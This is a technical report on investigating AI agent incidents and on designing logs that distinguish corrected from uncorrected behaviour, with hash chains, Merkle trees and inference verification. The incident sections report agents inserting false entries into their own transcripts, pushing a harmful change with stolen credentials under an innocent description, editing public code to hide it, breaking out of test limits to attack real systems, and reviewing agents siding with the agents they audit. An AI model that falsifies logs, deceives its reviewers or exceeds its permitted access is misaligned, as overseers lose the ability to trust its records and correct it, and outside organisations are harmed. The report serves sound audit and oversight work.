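Most of the transcripts that METR did have were incomplete. The agents worked in containers, isolated software environments that were sometimes reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed everything it had done since then from its transcript. Other transcripts end while the agent was apparently still running.

To estimate how much was missing, METR drew another 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and only the likely author for six more. Two of those six came from the same agent, during a stretch that a reset had erased. That agent later wrote in its chain of thought about finding messages it didn't remember sending. Others appeared on the board after their author's transcript had ended, in one case about three and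 a half hours later.

METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with that conclusion. However, a sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty, since a standard 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%.

The sample also includes only what agents posted. An agent that worked for an hour without writing to the board could lose that hour's work in a reset, and no message would show the loss.

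The missing parts cluster around resets and endings, when something unusual was happening to the run, so the remaining 93% of actions is not a random sample of the whole. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' own experiments had set off some of the resets. The most interesting moments may therefore be more likely to be missing than routine ones.

Investigators could detect these gaps only because the board was a separate log that kept its entries when a container reset. The board was also incomplete, because agents communicated in other places too. METR's copy covers one location on the package service, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the service.

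### When did each action happen?

The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these timestamps within the available time and computing power.

METR therefore built its own clock. Agents sometimes learned the real time from their surroundings, for example by running a command that prints the date. If an agent saw the time t₁ at step a and the time t₂ at step b, METR estimated the time of a step k between them as

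t₁ + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t₂ − t₁).

The formula assumes that every step takes the same amount of time. Suppose an agent sees 10:00 at step 100 and 12:00 at step 200. The formula puts step 150 at 11:00. But if a tool call at step 160 took an hour and the other steps split the remaining hour evenly, step 150 happened at about 10:30. If a supervisor sent a correction at 10:45, the reconstructed record would wrongly place step 150 after it. An investigator might then conclude that the correction caused something the agent had already done.

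METR checked its time estimates by hiding some of the known times and comparing them with the estimates, and by comparing other estimates with exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. Most estimates were quite accurate, which is good enough for METR's main account of events over hours and days. They are less reliable for ordering events a few minutes apart, and METR treats some of these orderings with caution. One scan seemed to show an agent tampering with its transcript before the main message board existed. METR thinks this is wrong and that a misplaced time is one possible explanation.

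### Can an intact log contain false entries?

METR found that agents had inserted false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. This seems at first to contradict OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Both can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. METR looked for this too and found no case where an agent succeeded. Agents edited some files within their own environments, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. An unaltered log can still contain something false. If someone entered a wrong account number in the wholesaler's supplier register, the invoice agent's transcript would record the wrong number.

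OpenAI's statement about scores also seems right. As METR understands it, the version of ExploitGym that OpenAI ran had no scorer that read transcripts, so a false entry could not have improved an agent's result.

But the statement is hard to accept if it means that monitors saw only what really happened. METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and it guesses that a model scoring the runs would have used the same transcripts. Unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record, they would have seen the false entries too. The word "observed" may explain part of the difference, since METR discovered the false entries only on its last visit, about ten days before both reports came out.

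METR's finding is the more important of the two for establishing what an agent did. The entries it found were obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed the preparations for them. METR found nothing subtler, and it would have expected some intermediate cases if agents had managed large-scale falsification. However, it could not rule out that it had missed some.

### AI agents as readers of the evidence

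Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average). At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of only one million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and METR had six days on site.

METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents scanned every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and picked out excerpts for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's researchers couldn't check all of it properly, and for several of the scans they didn't have time to read much of it.

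Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, which METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed the false entries. A later scan for tampering flagged 96 transcripts but still missed at least one case that METR knew about, so 7% is probably an underestimate.

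Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it an innocent-looking description. The reviewing agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

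About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so in those cases the model was reviewing its own conduct. METR did not catch the model lying about the transcripts but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

These problems affect some of METR's findings much more than others. When a reviewing agent claims to have found the action that produced a message, a person can check the transcript. The estimate that METR had most of the board activity rests on claims of this kind. Labels for motives are less reliable. The reviewing agents reported that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, but METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Some results also depended heavily on definitions. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition,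 and around 50% did under looser ones. A scan for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine.

METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no team could have read this much material in the time available, so the realistic alternative was to read a small sample and miss most of what happened.

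### A fast stop and a late discovery

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a much smaller case. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from a test system. Within an hour, AISI had ended all runs and isolated the relevant machines. Its staff then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

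AISI protected outsiders by stopping the runs, but this left the record incomplete. Nobody can tell from it whether agents in the unfinished runs would have broken the limits later. The 10 runs are therefore a minimum for how many would have involved a breach if AISI had let every run finish.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. If AISI had stopped that agent when the activity began on 25 July, some of the later runs might have gone differently. So 10 out of 122 is a misleading estimate of the odds that a single agent, working alone, would misbehave.

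AISI could compare transcripts with what outsiders saw. When someone publicly challenged an agent's harmful code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who visited the page later would have seen the edited version. AISI has since worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind, so the public traces are no longer a complete record either.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It covered 141,006 runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, in six runs, where a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, and nobody at the company had noticed any of them while the agents were running. The prompt told the models that they had no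 internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a search for them has to be extremely precise. If a scan wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, reviewers would have to pick the six real cases out of about 140 false alarms. Making the scan stricter would reduce the false alarms but could miss a real case, and reviewers can't tell from the cases it finds how many it misses. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents, and in September the company disclosed a fourth that the scan had missed.

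| | OpenAI's agents, as studied by METR | AISI | Anthropic, first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | About 1,300, nearly all from agents that used the message board | All 122 runs of one exercise | 141,006 runs with possible internet access |
| Activity found | About 700 agents joined the attack | 19 actions in 10 runs | 3 incidents in 6 runs |
| What stopped the agents | Many runs ended together for unknown reasons; Hugging Face then cut off access | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | No correction by Anthropic during the runs |
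| Main weakness of the record | Missing stretches, reconstructed times, heavy reliance on AI readers | Runs cut short, and agents that influenced later ones | Very rare events, discovered up to three months later |

The late discovery was bad for the organisations that the models had attacked, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the activity themselves. But the delay left better evidence of what the models do without correction. In one incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that its target was real, and ended the attack without anyone intervening. In four other runs, the older model Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Anthropic warns against reading much into this contrast, because the models faced different scenarios and the incidents were not a controlled experiment. Still, each run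 shows how one model behaved when left alone, unlike the OpenAI agents' runs that ended on 12 July.

Outsiders did interrupt one of the Anthropic incidents. Mythos 5 had uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, and the registry's security system removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. That number reflects both what the model did and how quickly the registry removed the package, and it would presumably have been higher if the package had stayed up for a day.

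AISI and Anthropic were both planning independent reviews with METR when they published their accounts. Anthropic was discussing giving METR access to all the transcripts, as well as the chance to query the models involved, which METR did not have with OpenAI's research model.

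## What must be logged to tell corrected from uncorrected behaviour?

METR could not date the individual actions of OpenAI's agents or find out what ended so many of their runs on 12 July. It could have done both if the record had included a time for every action and an entry for each stop. Recording these requires no new technology, but someone has to decide to do it before a run begins.

### Each model step

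The first thing to save at each step is the exact text the model received. The conversation on the supervisor's screen may differ from that text, because the scaffold may have shortened the context, cleared old tool results or inserted guidance that the screen doesn't show. If compaction had merged the two Marsh firms into one line just before the agent drafted its payment, only the exact input would show that the model had no way to tell which account was right.

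The record should also include the model's full output, with whatever chain of thought the developer makes available, and the result of every tool call. A filter between the model and the tool can change or block a call, so the scaffold should save the call both as the model wrote it and as the tool received it. The scaffold's entry may be the only record of a blocked call.

The record should contain the exact version of the model that answered, because the name in the request may not specify it. The wholesaler might request "gpt-4", for example, and get an answer from the dated version "gpt-4-0613". The record should also contain the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words, because a scaffold can change them during a run.

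Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and other components such as filters. Each record should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the component that produced it. They also want a log of changes for every new model version, covering training data and scaffold code, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

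They recommend that developers record more than a tool's calls and results. The record should also include the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for example), any errors and their causes, and how the agent gained access. In the invoice run, suppose someone renamed the two Marsh entries in the register that afternoon. Without a record of the register's earlier state, an investigator who opened it the next day would struggle to see how the agent had confused them.

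The paper's table of useful information has no separate entry for corrections. A supervisor's message would fall under user prompts, and a guard's refusal under the scaffold's outputs. But if the supervisor typed the right account number directly into the draft, a developer could follow the table closely and still not record that she made the change.

### Each correction

A correction therefore needs its own record, whatever its kind. For the supervisor's message, it would look like this:

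| Field | In the invoice run | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made it | The supervisor, from her own login | Whether a person, a guard or another agent stepped in |
| Kind | A message to the agent | What it could have changed or erased |
| State before | Draft 1, to the account of Marsh Packing | What the mistake was |
| State just after | The same draft, with four more words in the context | Whether the correction fixed the mistake or the agent did |
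| Reason | The draft names the wrong firm | Whether she had seen an error or was making a routine check |
| Time issued | 10:02:21 | What she could have known when she stepped in |
| Time it took effect | 10:02:26 | Which steps it could have influenced |
| Last event before it | The payment system saved draft 1 | What she was reacting to, if the clocks disagree |

Supervisors are more likely to leave the reason for a correction blank than any other field, and it affects the statistics. The wholesaler's failure rate without corrections could only be narrowed to between 1.0% and 7.0% because nobody knew how many of the 60 corrected runs would have failed. If the supervisor had marked 20 of the 60 as routine checks on runs picked at random, those 20 would be much closer to a fair sample than the 40 in which she had seen an error. Choosing a reason from a short menu would take her a second or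 two.

When a correction takes effect depends on its kind. A message takes effect when the scaffold adds it to the context, and a block takes effect when the agent receives the refusal. A stop can take much longer. If staff order a thousand runs to end and the last one ends ten minutes later, what the agents do in those ten minutes is still uncorrected behaviour, unless they could see that others were disappearing.

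### Source labels, run identifiers and clocks

A source label identifies who or what produced each part of the context or log. The scaffold should attach the label when the text arrives and store it separately from the text. Otherwise, an invoice containing the words "message from the supervisor" could be mistaken for a correction. The label doesn't have to appear in the model's input, where it might change the agent's behaviour.

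Labels let the scaffold mark every later step that a correction could have influenced through the context. The scaffold marks a step as exposed if its context contains the supervisor's message. When compaction replaces the message with a summary, the summary gets the same mark, and so does any note that the agent writes afterwards and loads into a later run. When the agent compares account numbers for Holt & Son an hour later, the log will show that the supervisor's advice was still in its context.

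An exposure mark shows only that the advice could have made a difference, not that it did. The marks can also become useless by spreading to every new run, which happens if all runs load the same notes file and one corrected run has added to it. The wholesaler would then have to keep some runs on an older copy of the file for comparison. Changes outside the context, such as a renamed register entry, need marks too.

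Investigators also have to match the transcript to logs kept by other systems. The simplest way is to give each run an identifier and send it with every tool call, so that the payment system's log contains the same identifier as the transcript. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems, notes that conventions now exist for passing such identifiers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent that reaches a tool by an unapproved route may not send the identifier, but if each run has its own login, the tool can still record which run connected.

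Corrections often happen within seconds of the behaviour they correct, so a small clock error can reverse their order in the record. Suppose the payment system's clock runs 20 seconds fast. It would record saving the wrong draft at 10:02:26, five seconds after the supervisor typed her message, and the agent would appear to have made the mistake after she warned it. Synchronising all machines to the same time source prevents most such errors. The scaffold should also number its entries, so that the order of the events it handles doesn't depend on any clock.

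### The invoice run, logged twice

An ordinary chat history of the invoice run might contain only three items: the text of the invoice, "check the account number" and "Paid £8,400 to Marsh Packaging". The first two are labelled "user" and the third "assistant". A reader would probably assume that the request to check came with the invoice and that the agent got the payment right the first time. The wrong draft is missing because the agent wrote it in the payment system rather than the chat, and the history doesn't show that a supervisor was involved.

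A fuller record of the same minute could look like this, with one run identifier on every entry and all times in UTC:

| Entry | Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01:40 | Invoice mailbox | Invoice from Marsh Packaging for £8,400 enters the context |
| 2 | 10:01:52 | Model, step 1 | Searches the supplier register for "Marsh" |
| 3 | 10:01:53 | Supplier register | Returns Marsh Packaging (account ending 5561) and Marsh Packing (account ending 2207) |
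| 4 | 10:02:05 | Model, step 2 | Drafts a payment of £8,400 to account 2207 |
| 5 | 10:02:06 | Payment system | Saves draft 1 |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | Supervisor | Issues correction C1, "check the account number"; the last event before it is entry 5 |
| 7 | 10:02:24 | Model, step 3 | Writes "Draft saved. Review, then send" in its chain of thought and opens the draft; input sent at 10:02:18, without C1 |
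| 8 | 10:02:26 | Scaffold | Adds C1 to the context |
| 9 | 10:02:33 | Model, step 4 | Searches the register again; input contains C1 |
| 10 | 10:02:34 | Supplier register | Returns the same two entries |
| 11 | 10:02:45 | Model, step 5 | Changes the account to 5561 and sends the payment; input contains C1 |
| 12 | 10:02:47 | Payment system | Saves draft 2, keeps draft 1 and pays Marsh Packaging |
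| 13 | 10:31:00 | Supervisor | Adds the reason for C1: the draft named the wrong firm |

(A real log would also store the full input, the model version and the sampling settings for each step.)

Entry 7 is the most useful one for the supervisor's manager because it shows that the agent planned to review the draft without the supervisor's help. The scaffold sent the input for that step three seconds before she issued her correction, and the model's output arrived three seconds after. Someone reading a log with only the time of issue would think she had prompted the review. It is still unknown whether the review would have caught the wrong account, since it might only have confirmed that the amount was right.

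### Why corrections are added and never overwrite

The payment system in this log keeps draft 1 after saving draft 2, and the supervisor's reason is a new entry rather than a change to entry 6. With a log like this, anyone can reconstruct the state at any moment up to the present by applying the entries in order up to that point. If draft 2 had overwritten draft 1, only the current state would be left.

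The same rule applies to rollbacks. When someone restores a run to an earlier snapshot, the log should gain a new entry, such as "restored to the state at entry 40", and keep entries 41 to 60. The container resets at OpenAI did not preserve the record in this way.

When the supervisor adds her reason half an hour later, she already knows how the run ended and may remember her reason differently. The time on entry 13 at least shows the delay. If she later finds she was wrong, she adds another entry. Someone with access to the files could still break the rule against overwriting, so the log also needs protection against alteration.

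### When switching off a control also switches off its log

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives an example of logging that depended on the control it was supposed to record. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not protect the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

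Anthropic could still investigate because it had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message a person had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they identified a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

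This result is reassuring, but it doesn't replace the missing entries. Claude Sonnet 5 is a different detector from the original classifiers, so its flags don't show what those classifiers would have blocked. The review also came too late for anyone to act on a flag during the conversation.

Those eleven months could have been informative if Anthropic's setting had switched off only the blocking and left the recording on. The log would then have contained the exchanges that the classifiers would have stopped, and the models' answers. The researchers at Meta tested their guard for coding agents this way, letting it detect problems without acting on them, which shows what happens when nobody intervenes.

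Blocking, detecting and recording should therefore have separate switches, and every change to a switch needs a log entry, since the change is itself a correction. It also helps to regularly send a harmless test message that the guard should always flag, and to raise an alarm if no entry appears. Without this test, operators can't tell whether an empty log means that nothing was flagged or that logging is broken.

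The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's plan to gather, centralise and maintain logs of all critical AI development activity by the time its models can largely automate AI research. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls should make such mistakes less likely, but the log still needs to keep working when one happens.

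### What the common logging standard records

Few companies will design a log from scratch, and many will use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* lists the fields for generative AI, which cover most of what must be logged for a model step. They include the system prompt, the messages in the order the model received them, the output, the model requested and the model that answered, the sampling settings, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

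The list has no field for a human correction or approval. Each message in its examples has a role, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", but no author or timestamp. The supervisor's message and the invoice would both have the role "user". An automated guard could store its verdict in the evaluation fields, which hold a score and an explanation, but those fields don't show whether the guard then acted.

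TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a software vendor's commentary on version 1.40 of the conventions, finds the same gap. It adds that nothing ties an approval to the specific action it authorised. If the supervisor in the invoice run had approved draft 1 and the agent had then changed the account number, the record would have to show which draft she approved.

Some of the fields that do exist may also be empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* leaves it to developers to switch on the recording of input messages and system prompts. With the default settings, the wholesaler might know that the model received 3,000 tokens at 10:02:18 but not what they were.

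OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as in development and has moved them to a separate repository, created in May 2026, so a later version may add a field for corrections. Until then, the wholesaler can define its own correction event with the eight fields above and attach it to the run's identifier, but other companies' software may not recognise the event. Standard fields are meant to prevent this kind of problem because, as TrueFoundry points out, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

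### Privacy, storage and secrecy

OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default, for good reasons. An older version of its rules, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires logging software to offer a way to turn off the capture of prompts and outputs, citing private information and the size of the data.

The size problem comes partly from how the scaffold stores inputs. The model receives the whole context again at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens and the scaffold saves every input in full, it stores k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, or 20.1 million for 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. If the scaffold instead saves each piece of text once, along with an ordered list of the pieces the model received at each step, it stores 200,000 tokens plus the lists and can still reproduce every input exactly.

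Privacy is a harder problem because invoices contain names and bank details, and a log of corrections also records how the supervisor does her job. If her manager uses it to count her mistakes, she may correct the agent less often or avoid the logged channel. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, with more complete versions available to investigators who need them. The redaction has to give each value its own label and use that label throughout. If software replaces every account number in the invoice run with "[removed]", the wrong draft and the right one look identical. Calling one number "account A" and the other "account B" would hide the numbers but keep the mistake visible.

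The three authors also recommend keeping complete logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. Logs should last longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as with agents that help with financial decisions or make purchases. The invoice agent would qualify, and its logs should last several months because a supplier may notice a missing payment only at the end of a quarter.

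After the initial period, keeping full logs only for corrected runs would remove the uncorrected runs needed for comparison. The wholesaler could keep full logs for all 60 corrected runs, the 10 known failures and a random 100 of the other 930, and reduce the rest to times, identifiers, source labels and outcomes. When it deletes the text of an entry, it should leave the entry in place and note when and why it deleted the text, so that nobody mistakes the deletion for a gap in the agent's activity.

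Some developers promise approved customers that they will store no data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict rules about who qualifies could at least reduce misuse. A customer with such an agreement can still keep its own log. If the wholesaler did this, it would have its side of every exchange, but not the developer's internal records.

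Trade secrets need a different remedy, because redacting the scaffold's code or the model itself would remove what an investigator wants to examine. The paper proposes controlled access for serious cases, such as work on the developer's premises or a special interface to the model with technical support. METR had this kind of access during its six days at OpenAI. The public still depends on what the developer lets the investigators publish. When Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the August Risk Report, the review included the objection that the company had completely redacted one informative incident when it could have published an abstracted version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the report anyway.

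Developers may also withhold the chain of thought from their customers. In that case, the wholesaler can record how many reasoning tokens the model produced, for which OpenTelemetry has a field, but not their content. Entry 7 would then show only that the agent opened the draft, and the manager would not see the words "Review, then send". The wholesaler should still save the identifier that the developer assigns to each response. If the developer has kept the reasoning, an investigator can use that identifier to request the reasoning for a particular response.

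## How can anyone tell that the log has not been altered?

The detailed log of the invoice run contains one entry in the agent's favour. Entry 7 shows that the agent had already planned to review its draft when the supervisor's correction reached it. If the manager lets the agent work unsupervised because of that entry, it matters a great deal that nobody wrote it after the correction.

### Who would want to change it?

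An agent with write access to its own log could remove records of its mistakes. It could do this on its own initiative, but *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a blog post on digital forensics, points out that an attacker can also use a malicious prompt to instruct it to suppress or falsify records. Even an agent that can't edit the log may be able to get false statements into it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

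The people who make corrections also have motives to alter the log. If the supervisor had typed a wrong account number and the agent had used it, deleting her message would make the loss of £8,400 look like the agent's error. A company that sells the agent could also benefit from deleting corrections when nothing has gone wrong, because it could then present 1,000 runs with 60 corrections as 1,000 unsupervised runs.

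*FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several ways the provider running the model can save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, cutting the context short or reusing the answer to a similar request. If the provider switched models, the customer's log would still name the model it paid for, and an investigator would blame the wrong one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 did not statistically match the original model's. Some of these mismatches may have been due to configuration errors.

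### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to have the scaffold send each entry to a logging service on another machine. The service accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones, and the agent has no login for it. However, the scaffold still decides what to send.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the scaffold writes the record. Evidence can then be lost even when nobody tampers with it. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps like this affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The rejection is an automated correction, so these records make corrected behaviour look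 uncorrected.

The researchers found the gaps because they kept a second record, outside the scaffold, of everything that passed between it and the model and of the processes that it started. They then compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the scaffold's record was an invention. In one test, this method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. (The 84 include SWE-agent's incomplete records, so the rules presumably exempted that known fault.)

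Reading a single record carefully worked much less well. In a separate set of 115 altered records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The second record can also come from the host machine. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to capture the agent's encrypted network traffic and its requests to the machine. An agent that gained administrator access might be able to switch off this monitoring, so the captured data should be sent off the machine immediately.

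An operator that controls both records can still change both. Records held by other companies are harder for it to change. The wholesaler could check every payment in the agent's log against the bank's log to find invented payments, then check every payment in the bank's log against the agent's to find missing ones.

Corrections are harder to confirm this way than payments, because no bank or supplier receives a copy of a correction such as "check the account number". The wholesaler would have to create an outside record, for example by sending all corrections through a service that another team runs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example with approvals. An agent's log contains a user's confirmation of an email, but the server that issues approvals has no matching entry. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it is weak evidence that a person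 approved anything.

### A hash chain with four entries

A tamper-evident log is designed so that people can detect later changes to its entries. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that have the same hash.

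In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and ‖ means joining two strings, then

h₁ = H(e₁) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here is a shortened log of the invoice run, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent drafts payment to account 2207 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supervisor: "check the account number" | b904 |
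| 3 | Agent searches the register again | 52da |
| 4 | Agent pays account 5561 | e83f |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Agent decides to check the account number". A checker joins entry 1's hash, 7c1e, to the new text, computes the hash and gets 19c6. The stored hash is b904, so the check fails at entry 2. If the same person also replaces b904 with 19c6, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because its stored hash was computed from b904 and entry 3's text.

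The forger can also recompute the hashes of entries 3 and 4. The whole chain then passes the check, but it ends in a new hash, such as 40bb. Only someone who kept the original final hash, e83f, can detect the forgery.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain ending in 52da, and every check passes. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is always valid, so a checker needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from outside the log.

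The wholesaler should therefore regularly send its latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained log for robots, notes that the interval between these copies determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. The invoice run took only 67 seconds from the invoice's arrival to payment, so with hourly copies, someone could delete the record of the whole run before the next copy was sent. Sending a hash after every correction and before any rollback or restart would be safer.

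Hash-chained logs need little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a run with 1,000 events would need about half a megabyte. Even so, *Auditable Agents* (2026) found only two approaches in its survey that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

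If Marsh Packaging wants proof that the log contains its payment, a chain is inconvenient. The wholesaler would have to supply the later entries, or at least their hashes, up to a final hash that Marsh trusts. With a Merkle tree, the proof is much shorter. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. For four entries, this is

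root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)),

where a to d are the hashes of the entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the wholesaler supplies the entry, a, and H(c ‖ d). Marsh hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c ‖ d), and compares the answer with the root.

Four entries need two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. Marsh doesn't see any other supplier's entries. (Each entry should include a random value, because otherwise Marsh could guess the text of a neighbouring entry and use its hash to confirm the guess.)

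In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a version of this tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, where a chain might need 800 MB. It can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Their design also lets a company delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help the wholesaler remove private data.

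Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner may be dishonest. A dishonest wholesaler could show its insurer a log that includes the supervisor's correction and show customers another that omits it. Each log would pass its own checks. The insurer and a customer could discover the discrepancy by comparing root hashes, so recipients need to exchange these hashes or get them from a public source. Whatever the log's design, tampering will go undetected unless someone runs the checks.

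Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It uses the same kind of tree, as Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?*. Anyone can search the logs for a false certificate in their own name. Agent logs are mostly private, so the wholesaler would have to appoint someone to check them.

### Did the stated model produce this output?

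The log of the invoice run records the model version that the provider reported. Inference verification checks whether that report is correct by giving the stated model the recorded input and output, then comparing its internal calculations or word choices with the record. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the text at once. The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between machines.

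*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint while the model generates text. Every 32 tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, since rounding affects large numbers least. In the paper's tests, unaltered runs always passed, and runs with the wrong model or an altered prompt always failed.

The result for altered prompts suggests that if someone deleted the supervisor's message from the recorded input, the later fingerprints might no longer match. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are harder to detect, and her message was only four words in a long context.

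A fingerprint also doesn't show that the model chose the recorded words. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and store a perfectly valid fingerprint. Their first method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words instead. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ, and many systems then add random noise g, multiplied by a temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider records the seed that generated the noise, a checker can repeat the choice. The divergence is

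δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

where t̂ is the checker's token and t* the recorded one.

Suppose T is 1 and the checker calculates a score of 4.0 plus noise of 0.2 for account 5561, and 3.0 plus 0.5 for account 2207. The checker picks 5561. If the log says 2207, then δ = 4.2 − 3.5 = 0.7. δ is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% did between honest machines. A single mismatch usually proves little, so the checker averages δ over many tokens. This makes the method good at detecting that a cheaper model was used but poor at detecting one altered word, which a hash chain would catch.

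The table compares TOPLOC and Token-DiFR with three other methods. AUC measures how well a test separates honest from altered outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. "4-bit" is a compressed copy of the model that needs fewer computing resources to run.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | No errors in its developers' tests | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, 0.26 ms per token, 81 ms to check | Model weights and stored fingerprints |
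| Token-DiFR | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens; subtler changes can take thousands | Nothing for the provider | Model weights and the seed |
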